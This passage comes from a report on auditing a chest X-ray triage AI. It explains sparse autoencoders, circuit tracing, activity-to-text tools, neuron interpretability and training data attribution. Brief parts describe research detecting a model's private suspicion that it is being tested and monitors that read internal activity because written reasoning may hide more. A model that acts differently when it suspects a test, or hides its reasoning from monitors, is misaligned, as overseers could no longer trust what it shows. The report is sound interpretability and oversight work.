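An image encoder gives no reasons, so an auditor has to work from its activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-describes this activity as a few active features from a long list. For the representation *z* of a film, it computes

$$a=\max(0,\,Wz+c),\qquad \hat z=d_0+\sum_k a_k d_k$$

Here $a_k$ is the strength of feature *k*, and $d_k$ is the pattern that this feature adds to the rebuilt representation $\hat z$. Training adjusts *W*, *c* and the patterns so that $\hat z$ stays close to *z* while almost all the strengths are zero. The 768 numbers for a film might become 40 active features out of 10,000.

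The features come without names, so a person or a language model looks at the films that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that labeling can be difficult and that the features can have unpredictable gaps in what they cover.

The triage tool's classifier is linear, so an autoencoder can split the sum inside it exactly:

$$w\cdot z+b=(b+w\cdot d_0)+\sum_k a_k\,(w\cdot d_k)+w\cdot(z-\hat z)$$

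The last term is the part of the sum that the autoencoder did not capture. An invented breakdown for film 4471 might look like this.

| Part of the sum | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Constant | −1.0 |
| Feature 212, "visible lung edge" | +1.4 |
| Feature 3087, "patient lying down" | −1.7 |
| All other features | +0.2 |
| Part the autoencoder missed | +0.3 |
| Total | −0.8 |

A total of −0.8 gives the score of 0.31. Without feature 3087, the total would be 0.9 and the score 0.71, just enough for a flag. This fits the explanation card, which shows that the tool did badly on films edited to look as if the patient was lying down. But if the 0.3 that the autoencoder missed were also removed, the score would be 0.65, too low for a flag. The conclusion that the patient's position kept the film from being flagged therefore depends on a part of the total that nobody can interpret.

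The label could also be wrong. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who cannot stand, so feature 3087 might respond to the machine rather than the patient's position. An auditor can check this with films of patients lying down under a fixed machine and films of patients sitting up in front of a portable one.

Engineers often validate a feature by removing it and measuring how the output changes. With a linear classifier, removing a feature from the 768 input numbers doesn't test whether its label is right, because the change in score can be calculated in advance. The tester has to edit the X-ray instead. If a feature is labelled "chest drain", editing the drain out of the image should bring the feature's strength close to zero and lower the score by about the predicted amount.

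Another test replaces the real activity with the autoencoder's version and lets the model continue from there. In a forum post, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated how much this hurt language models. With one of the best autoencoders of the time inserted at a single layer, a model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. He argued that papers had made the damage look small by reporting prediction error on an ordinary scale. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing the error takes more computing power when it is already low. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, largely agreed but replied that the conversion into computing power is hard to do well, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

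Those figures are two years old and concern text. The triage company can measure the damage for its own tool by feeding the classifier $\hat z$ instead of *z* and counting the flags that change.

### Circuit tracing

An autoencoder lists the active features at one point in a network. Circuit tracing estimates how features at earlier points produced them. The result is a graph for a single output, in which the nodes are features and the links are the estimated effects of one feature on another.

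For the rigged code tool, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues drew an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate these effects. Features for "ends in 91" were already active while Opus was processing the question, so it had computed the answer before it called the tool. Its final reply drew more strongly on this early answer than on the tool's output of 492. The graph therefore explains why Opus gave its own answer instead of the tool's, which its written reply left unexplained.

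Such graphs are hard to build. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an autoencoder's feature typically combines a huge number of neurons, each of which responds to its input in its own non-linear way. Tracing all of them can make the circuit too large to use. They instead use a transcoder, a network that imitates a whole layer with a few active features, so the graph can go through the transcoder rather than the layer's neurons.

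A graph built this way describes the imitation, and the real model may work differently. Bushnaq's objection also becomes more serious, because a circuit needs substitutes at several layers and each can add error. The links are estimated from gradients, which are reliable only for small changes. A tester should therefore check each link by weakening the earlier feature in the real model and seeing whether the later one changes as the graph implies.

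For film 4471, the breakdown above shows how the features produced the score. Circuit tracing would also show how the encoder computed the "patient lying down" feature, but an investigator needs that only if the feature's label is still in doubt.

### Translating activity into text

Several newer tools turn a language model's activity into words, and the simplest produce a list. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one of these, the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its layers. It averages measurements of the model's sensitivity, some of them very noisy, over many positions in a text. Their improved version sorts the activity into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor readings. They ask readers to treat the results like early findings a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

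Fraser-Taliente and colleagues went further and produced whole paragraphs. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The first turns a piece of activity into a description. The second receives only that description and tries to rebuild the activity. As Anthropic explains in its summary of the method, nobody can check directly what a piece of activity means, so the researchers count a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. They measure this as

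$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean}}$$

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.70. Initial training on ordinary text summaries brought the two models' FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

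This training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true. The two models could in theory have developed a private code that reads like English but means something else. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

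The researchers also tested whether the descriptions match the causes of the model's output. Opus had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activity at the end of that line pointed to "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, rebuilt the activity from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activity. When they added it strongly enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the change worked only about half the time. In the number experiment, they used the same method to change "reward" to "penalty", and Opus gave odd numbers more often. This is better evidence because the edited description did not include the answer that the edit produced.

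In a third case, the descriptions helped researchers find a real fault in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly referred to that language well before the reply began, and the model seemed to be treating the user as someone who was probably not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to look for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found some.

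The main weakness of these descriptions is that they contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. False claims were common, and further training did not make them rarer. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby positions were more reliable than those that appeared once. Removing a true claim from a description usually made the reconstruction worse than removing a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

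Anyone can check an invented chronicle against the text, but not a claim that the model privately suspects a test, so the researchers compared groups of conversations. The descriptions mentioned tests more often in conversations from real tests than in ordinary use, and making the tests more realistic reduced the mentions. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and in both the user was designing an evaluation. These results support using the method to compare groups of conversations, but they are much weaker evidence that any single sentence in a description is true.

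This method does not work on the X-ray encoder as it stands. The encoder produces no text, so copies of it cannot write or read descriptions. A developer would have to train a separate language model to describe the encoder's 768 numbers, but that model's descriptions would also reflect what X-rays usually show, so it might mention a drain only because most films like this one have one.

### The debate over complete explanations

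Researchers turned to autoencoders because they had mostly given up on interpreting single neurons, the individual units in a network's layers. In one image model, the same neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons wherever they do not interfere. If so, the combination of concepts in a neuron is arbitrary, and a second network, the autoencoder, has to separate them before anyone can study them.

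Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that this was a misreading of the evidence, including evidence he had helped to publish. In his account, a neuron usually starts with one job and then takes on related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated jobs.

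Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main function in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. About 7% more have two related functions. He grants that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activity and what one counts as a single function. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. He also retrained InceptionV1, an old image model, with modern design improvements. At least 99% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

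Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more formal tests. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the specialised parts of another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using only a neuron's description, a second model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That comparison is fairly easy, since random text rarely resembles a neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron's activity and replaced it with what the description predicted. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.

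Work at Anthropic supports part of the argument. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron added the name "John" for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel, so the inputs that activate it would look incoherent even though it contributes the same thing each time. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these represent concepts related to the fact.

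In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company that already has labels for the feature it is worried about should therefore start with an ordinary classifier.

Critics mostly doubt that reading a model's neurons amounts to understanding the model. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal processes.

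In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) tested whether the sparsity holds across 23 open models. It fixed the permitted rise in error at 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model needed for each word fragment. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Reading 286,000 neurons at one second each would take 79 hours for a single word fragment. The group also found that the model Goodfire tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, when the part that Goodfire left untouched is included.

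Size is a smaller obstacle for the X-ray tool. A standard vision transformer with about 87 million weights has roughly 37,000 such neurons, and AI agents could draft a description of each. Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neurons have one job may not apply here, because it comes from a language model and the image model he found readable has a different design. But an auditor could still search the descriptions for drains, lettering and machine types, and test the neurons that match.

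The laboratories have become less interested in complete explanations. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Anthropic's team used to focus on breaking networks into understandable parts and describing how those parts interact. Lindsey writes that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because Anthropic needs to find out why its models have misbehaved. He also sees a more urgent need for monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, because its written reasoning may reveal less.

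Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who build activity-to-text tools, advise scepticism about individual factual claims in the descriptions these tools produce. They suggest using the descriptions to form hypotheses that other methods then check. A supplier that offers a hospital such descriptions as its main proof of safety is making a stronger claim than the inventors do. Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, an auditor needs to know why a model reached a particular decision, and a description of each part does not explain that.

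### What to ask for

The hospital can ask for evidence from each source in the form of a test. The pass marks below are illustrative.

| Evidence | What to ask for | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Hint tests on the exact version in use, with hints in both notes and films | The text credits the hint in 95% of at least 60 moved answers |
| Sparse autoencoder | Labels for the 20 features that affect scores most | Each label sorts at least 90 of 100 new films correctly, including lookalikes; using the rebuilt numbers changes at most 10 flags in 1,000 films |
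| Circuit graph | The five strongest links behind a disputed output | For each link, weakening the earlier feature has the predicted effect on at least 45 of 50 similar inputs, and a larger one than weakening a random feature |
| Activity turned into text | Unedited descriptions from several positions, for inputs with and without a planted fact | They mention the fact in at least 80 of 100 inputs that contain it and at most 5 of 100 that do not |

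The hospital can show radiologists the report writer's reasons if it passes the hint test and a user test also shows a benefit. Even if the descriptions of internal activity pass their test, the auditor should treat them only as leads, because when a method finds 80% of planted facts, the detail that matters in one case may still be invented. The auditor should confirm each lead by changing the input, searching the training data or using another tool, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did.

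The hospital can do some of this work without the company's weights. Its log stores the 768 numbers for every film, and a year of these records is enough to train a sparse autoencoder. The hospital can also estimate the classifier's weights, because $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ equals $w\cdot z+b$ for every logged score *s*. With exact scores, 769 films that differ enough would be sufficient to solve for the 768 weights and *b*. With rounded scores, a regression on several thousand films should give a close estimate. This would reveal the triage company's classifier, so the contract should state that the hospital may do it for safety checks. Circuit graphs and descriptions of the encoder's neurons require the encoder's weights, so the triage company should make sure its licence allows an auditor to examine them.

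## Tracing an output back to training data

In the invented breakdown of film 4471, a feature labelled "patient lying down" kept the score below the threshold. An investigator who confirms this will want to know where the classifier learned to count that feature against a pneumothorax. A few wrong labels among the 12,000 training films could be responsible, and the triage company could correct them. Training data attribution is meant to find them by scoring how much each training example contributed to an output.

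Many tracing tools find the training examples that resemble an output, which is easier than finding the ones that influenced it. Resemblance and influence can differ completely. Suppose the training set contains two copies of a film and someone gives the tool a third. Both copies match it perfectly, but deleting either one would hardly change the score because the other would remain.

### Searching for matching text

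*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that very quickly finds exact text matches between an OLMo language model's answer and its training data. The OLMo models' complete training data is public, and the tool searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of it.

Scanning so much text for each answer would take too long, so the developers prepare an index in advance. It lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. To find the longest match from a given point in the answer, the software looks up where the rest of the answer would belong in this order. Texts with the same opening words sit side by side, so one of the two entries next to that place must share the longest opening with the rest of the answer. The software needs only one lookup per starting point and can run the lookups at the same time.

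The tool discards matches that run past the end of a sentence or lie inside a longer match. It keeps the rarest remaining matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Then it ranks the documents by the distinctive words they share with the question and the answer. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average. The machine had no graphics processors but needed 40 terabytes of fast disk space.

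Tracing an output to training documents that contain the same words helps users check facts. When a model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", a user could open the web pages containing those words and judge how reliable those pages were. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer or evidence for it.

Suppose the triage company adds a report writer trained on radiology reports. The phrase "no evidence of pneumothorax" might occur in 50,000 of them, and ten picked at random would not show why the model wrote it about this patient. A match to a rare phrase from a single report would be more informative, but displaying that report could expose another patient's details.

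Exact matching also fails when a model changes a few words. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues measured this on computer code in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026). They cut fragments from a collection of 100,000 snippets, so they knew the source of each, and replaced some frequent names in the fragments with random strings. They then compared how well OLMoTrace and their own hybrid search found the sources. The table gives mean reciprocal ranks in percent. A search scores 100 when the right source comes first, 50 when it comes second and 33 when it comes third.

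| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | Hybrid search |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 15 tokens | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 60 tokens | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 480 tokens | 67.3 | 99.3 |

Each renamed word breaks a long match into short pieces that occur in many files. The hybrid search works better because it doesn't need an unbroken match. It turns the fragment into a list of numbers, retrieves the 100 most similar snippets, and ranks them by the short character sequences they share with the fragment. Gurioli and colleagues left out code that does the same job in a different way, since it may have no single source. Medical wording varies just as much, so an exact search would not connect "small left apical pneumothorax" with "a little air at the top of the left lung".

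For images, the usual shortcut is to rank training images by how close their representations are to the new image's. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) tested this on generated images that particular training images were known to have influenced. Ranking with general image encoders such as CLIP did well above chance, but the paper concludes that judging visual similarity is a different task from attributing influence.

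### Which examples changed the output

The direct way to learn whether a training example changed an output is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. This method, called leave-one-out retraining, takes one training run per example. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. The derivation here follows *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026).

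Training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss *L* over *n* examples:

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(x_i,\theta)$$

Now give one example *x* a small extra weight ε. The best weights become

$$\theta_\varepsilon=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(x_i,\theta)+\varepsilon L(x,\theta)$$

Setting ε to −1/*n* cancels the example's share of the average, which amounts to removing it. At a minimum all slopes are zero, so

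$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla L(x_i,\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\nabla L(x,\theta_\varepsilon)=0$$

where ∇*L* is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

$$H\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla L(x,\theta^*)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(x,\theta^*)$$

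*H* is the Hessian, a table of how each slope changes as each weight changes. It describes the curvature of the average loss. Multiplying by −1/*n* gives the predicted change in the weights after removal. Multiplying that by the gradient at a test example *x'* gives the predicted change in its loss:

$$L(x',\theta_{-x})-L(x',\theta^*)\approx\frac{1}{n}\nabla L(x',\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(x,\theta^*)$$

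Here $\theta_{-x}$ are the weights after retraining without *x*. A positive result means the test loss would rise without *x*, so *x* helped.

Suppose a model with one weight, θ, estimates the mean of 1, 2 and 6. Its loss on each number is half the squared error, ½(θ − *x*)², so training gives θ = 3. The gradient for 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and the curvature is 1. The formula predicts that removing 6 will change the estimate by ⅓ × (−3) = −1. At a test point of 2, the gradient is 3 − 2 = 1, so the predicted change in loss is ⅓ × 1 × (−3) = −1.

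| | With all three numbers | Predicted without 6 | True value without 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Loss at test point 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.125 |

The true fall in the loss is 0.375. The predicted fall of 1 is impossible because it would make a squared error negative. The formula is wrong partly because it uses the curvature for three numbers when only two remain, and partly because it treats the slope of the test loss as constant, although the loss flattens as the estimate approaches 2. Both errors shrink when each example is one among many. For a mean of 12,000 numbers, the predicted move would be within 0.01% of the true one.

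The triage company's classifier suits this formula well. To explain a score instead of a loss, the company puts the sum inside the classifier, *w·z + b*, in place of the test loss. The predicted change in film 4471's sum after removing training film *i* is then

$$\Delta_i\approx\frac{1}{n}(s_i-y_i)\,z'^{\top}H^{-1}z_i$$

where *z'* and $z_i$ are the two films' representations, each with a 1 added at the end to account for *b*. The classifier gives the training film the score $s_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if its label is pneumothorax and 0 if not.

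The right-hand part of the formula measures similarity, adjusted for curvature. The factor $s_i-y_i$ measures how far the classifier's score is from the label. Suppose two training films labelled "no pneumothorax" are equally similar to film 4471 by this measure, and the classifier scores one at 0.05 and the other at 0.80. The second film has 16 times as much influence, although a search for similar films would rank the two equally. It is also more likely to be mislabelled.

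The classifier's Hessian has only 769 rows and columns, so an ordinary computer can invert it. The company could even skip the formula and retrain the classifier 12,000 times, leaving out a different film each time. If each run takes a second, this takes three hours and 20 minutes. For an encoder with 87 million weights, the Hessian would have about 7.6 quadrillion entries and take up about 30 petabytes.

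### Approximations for large models

Large models therefore need a substitute for the Hessian. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three, which they applied to compressed gradients scaled to equal length.

GradSim ignores curvature and measures only how closely two gradients point in the same direction, so it can rank training examples in the opposite order from the influence formula. Suppose a model has two weights, the test gradient is (2, 1), and training examples A and B have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). The dot product with the test gradient is 2 for A and 1 for B. But if the loss has curvature 100 along the first weight and 1 along the second, the influence formula gives A a score of 0.02 and B a score of 1.

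TrackStar estimates the curvature from how the compressed gradients of the training examples and test questions vary together. It gives less weight to directions that nearly all the questions share, since these carry little information about any one question.

K-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its curvature table from two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients of its outputs. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights, so its full table would have about 348 billion entries, while the two smaller tables together have 1.2 million. The method assumes that the inputs and the gradients vary independently.

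Even with an exact Hessian, the formula can be wrong because its derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum, which is rarely so for neural networks. The formula also scores one example at a time, so it can miss a group of similar films that matter only together.

Some methods avoid these assumptions by following the training run step by step, which requires a detailed lineage record. They estimate what would have happened if one step had left out an example and the rest of the run had continued. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that existing versions assumed a simpler weight-update rule than AdamW, which most developers now use. They derived a version for AdamW and compared its estimates with real reruns. For GPT-2, an older language model, the rank correlation with the reruns rose from 0.48 to 0.84 at the smallest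 step size they tried. For a small image classifier trained with large steps, it rose only from 0.015 to 0.09, so the estimates were still nearly useless.

Retraining-based methods measure the effects of training examples directly instead of estimating them from gradients. Data Shapley averages the effect of adding an example to many subsets of the training data, much as SHAP does with features. Datamodels trains many models on random subsets and fits a formula that predicts the output based on which examples were in each subset. These methods can capture more than leave-one-out retraining, but they need so many training runs that developers seldom use them on large models.

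### What controlled tests found

An influence score is hard to check because nobody knows in advance which examples a model learned from. Sindlinger and colleagues got around this by training one language model on a full dataset and another on the same data after removing every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical pattern. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences evidently mattered for these questions, so a good method should rank those sentences near the top.

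Up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were of the right kind when the pattern was the use of words such as "few" after "there are", as in "There are few cars", where "There are all cars" would be wrong. The best result was 51% for certain rules about questions and negation, and 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". Results were also poor for facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both the subject and the answer, and only 26% did for a model trained on Wikipedia.

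Some of the other highly ranked sentences were reasonable results. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts, many of the highly ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked high because scaling the gradients to equal length gives very short texts too much weight.

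Among the approximations, K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was the weakest. Keyword search found the reflexive sentences perfectly, matched the best influence method on the question pattern and did worse elsewhere. It did poorly on facts partly because the test compared the scores for a right and a wrong sentence. Most of the words cancelled out, so keyword search had little more than the two competing answers to use. It did substantially better when given only the right sentence. In earlier studies that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, keyword search beat influence methods at finding the sources of facts.

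The experiment used small GPT-2-style models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, about 1/800 of OLMo's data. The team also ran each set-up only once, although influence estimates are sensitive to chance differences between training runs.

Removing relevant training examples may not change the model much. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how four open language models learn to decline unanswerable questions in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the most influence on this behaviour, then deleted them or doubled their weight. The effects were unstable, sometimes went in the wrong direction and did not reliably beat those for random examples. Rewriting the answers in the same examples changed the behaviour strongly and in the intended direction.

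Deletion seems to have worked better in *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026). The team fine-tuned language models on datasets, including one with harmful medical advice, in which half of the examples were deliberately bad. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the models' answers clearly less harmful. The harm in these datasets came from an obvious set of examples, whereas many examples in Luo and colleagues' ordinary data probably taught much the same thing.

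Influence on a single answer tends to favour training examples with similar wording, so Kowal and colleagues instead measured influence on a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait, such as "evil". This approach removed the harmful behaviour best across their datasets. An auditor could use it to look for the training reports that made a report-writing model overconfident in general, rather than tracing one overconfident sentence.

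Luo and colleagues' result suggests testing corrections as well as deletions for the X-ray classifier. An investigator who finds six wrong labels should correct them and retrain, because deleting the films would prevent the classifier from learning from them with the right labels.

### Methods that disagree

Two suppliers could trace the same output to entirely different training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models, each fine-tuned for five tasks. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activity, representations from a separate text encoder, and shared words.

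Agreement between families was low. Gradient rankings barely correlated with those from a separate encoder. In another test, a program used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Between families, accuracy exceeded 65% only for shared words and separate encoders. Within a family it was often above 75%, although related methods could still order the full set of documents quite differently. These patterns changed little across models.

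The documents each method ranked highest give some idea of why. Word-matching methods often picked up standard instructions that recurred in many prompts. Other methods sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff, though the two have no topic in common. Schoenegger and Roth compared the methods with one another but not with retraining, so their results can't show which family of methods is right. They suggest that each captures a different part of how data influences a model.

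They also warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports a desired claim. In a dispute over film 4471, a triage company might prefer a method that traces the fault to a public dataset rather than to the company's own labelling. The contract should therefore specify the method and its settings before anyone sees a result.

### Cost and access

Computing gradients for a very large model is now practical. The software library presented in *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) runs several influence methods on a language model with 110 billion weights using four graphics processors. In a small test on GPT-2, the library's best estimates had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the effects of actually removing training passages.

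The amount of training data is the harder problem. Each speed test covered 512 passages of 512 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens, and OLMo's training data is nearly 18 million times as large. Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples with an ordinary influence function, so a million would take 13 days at that rate. A simpler method, which only measures how strongly each example activates the direction for a trait, took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples and would take 16 hours for a million.

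Developers can save time by using a fast search to pick candidate training examples and computing influence only for those. But if the search and the influence method come from different families, the search may discard the examples that the influence method would have ranked highest. Schoenegger and Roth advise choosing both from the same family.

An outsider usually lacks the model as well. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) computed traces on a substitute model trained on the same data as the target, a small image classifier called ResNet-9. To test the traces, they trained 50 copies of the target on random parts of the data and checked how well each trace predicted the differences between the copies' outputs.

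| Model used for the trace | Size relative to the target | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same design and size | 1 | 0.32 |
| Same design, narrower | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Related design, very small | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-18, a less similar design | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.05 |

A similar design mattered more than a similar size, but even a substitute with an identical design reached only 0.32. Training the substitute to imitate the target's outputs barely helped, so query access to a product does not make up for not knowing how it is built.

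Models that had never seen the training data could also produce informative scores. For GPT-2, traces computed before fine-tuning did slightly better than traces computed afterwards (0.18 versus 0.16). This is useful for choosing data in advance but less reassuring for an investigator. A model cannot contain traces of examples it has not seen, so some of what these scores capture must be general features of the data and the design.

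Zhang and colleagues assumed full access to the training data throughout. Without that access, an outsider has no training examples to score and can only try a membership test, despite its weaknesses.

In the X-ray case, the triage company can trace scores to its 12,000 labelled films but not to the 800,000 that only the encoder company holds. The hospital has neither set, but it could ask for a file of about 37 megabytes containing the 768 numbers and the label for each labelled film. An auditor with that file and the training settings could retrain the classifier, remove films and correct labels without seeing an image or the encoder's weights.

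### Encoders that learned without labels

Influence functions for classifiers usually start from a loss that compares outputs with labels, but the encoder company had no labels. In *Where Did Your Model Learn That?*, Harilal, Rege and Bafghi (2024) define influence for self-supervised models by how stable an image's representation is when software alters the image, for example by cropping it. They used the scores to find duplicates and outliers and to analyse fairness. They also report that self-supervised models respond to influential data differently from supervised ones.

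Such a score has a narrower meaning than a trace to labelled films. It can indicate that a pretraining film helped shape how the encoder represents films like 4471, but not that the film taught the tool what a healthy lung looks like, because the encoder never learned what counts as healthy. The derivation also assumes that training minimises one fixed loss. The student-and-teacher training described at the start doesn't do this, because the teacher keeps changing as the student learns.

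To measure how a pretraining film affected the score of 0.31, the companies would have to retrain the encoder without it, recompute the 768 numbers for all 12,000 labelled films, and retrain the classifier. The effect of one film in 800,000 would almost certainly be smaller than the difference between two runs with different random seeds.

A question about a group of films is more useful and easier to answer than one about a single film. If the pretraining films came from nine hospitals, the encoder company could retrain the encoder with each hospital's films left out in turn. With three seeds for each hospital, this would take 27 training runs, plus three with all the films. These runs would be expensive even for a small encoder, but they could show whether films from one hospital's portable X-ray machines led the encoder to confuse the machine with the patient's position. The company could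 first try this on a tenth of the films.

Medical work on tracing is still at an early stage. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey of methods for brain scans, describes explanations by training example as "still evolving". *Enhancing Autism Detection Through Gaze Analysis Using Eye Tracking Sensors* applies training data attribution to networks that look for signs of autism in eye movements. It treats retraining-based methods as impractical for large datasets and complex models, and recommends gradient-based methods because they need less computation. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) attributes the outputs of models that combine images and text to patches of training samples. For X-rays, this could trace an output to the drain in a training film rather than to the whole film.

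The neuroimaging survey also describes a type of model that uses training examples directly. It compares parts of a new image with learned prototypes, each corresponding to a patch of a training image, and bases its decision on how well they match. Such a match shows a doctor a real step in the computation, which a separate search for similar images does not. Finding out whether the model would have decided differently without a given training image still requires retraining.

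### What a trace may honestly say

The company should word a trace according to what it has tested. The examples in this table are invented.

| What the company did | What it may say | What it may not say |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for exact text | "This phrase appears word for word in 14 training reports." | "The model took this phrase from these reports." |
| Searched for similar films | "Of the labelled training films, the software finds these most similar." | "The score is low because of these films." |
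| Estimated influence only | "We estimate that these films lowered the score most. We have not retrained the model to check." | "These films lowered the score." |
| Removed films and retrained | "Without these 20 films, the score is 0.46 instead of 0.31." | "These films caused the missed diagnosis." |

A radiologist needs a short text. Whether she benefits from seeing training films at all is a question for user tests. If the company shows them, it could write:

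> The software rates these five training films as the most similar to this one. Radiologists labelled four of them "no pneumothorax". We have not tested whether these films affected the score.

The company also needs permission to display the films, since each belongs to another patient.

An auditor needs enough detail to repeat the work and notice what it left out:

> We traced the score of film 4471 to the 12,000 labelled films behind release 3.0. We did not have the 800,000 films used to pretrain the encoder. Before the investigation, we chose to use influence functions with the classifier's full Hessian. Retraining without the 20 highest-ranked films raised the score from 0.31 to 0.46. In 100 trials, retraining without 20 random films with the same label gave scores between 0.30 and 0.32. Two radiologists reread the 20 highest-ranked films and found a pneumothorax in six that were labelled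 "no pneumothorax". Correcting those six labels and retraining gave a score of 0.44, which was still too low for the tool to flag the film.

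## Testing whether explanations help the people who use them

A heat map that correctly shows what drove a score, or an accurate list of similar training films, may not help a radiologist make better decisions. The hospital can find out whether they help only by watching radiologists work with and without them.

### The comparison that matters

An experiment to test whether explanations help radiologists needs three conditions: the radiologist alone, the radiologist with the tool's output, and the radiologist with both the output and an explanation. The effect of the explanation is the difference between the third condition and the second. Comparing the third with the first measures the effect of the whole product, most of which may come from the output.

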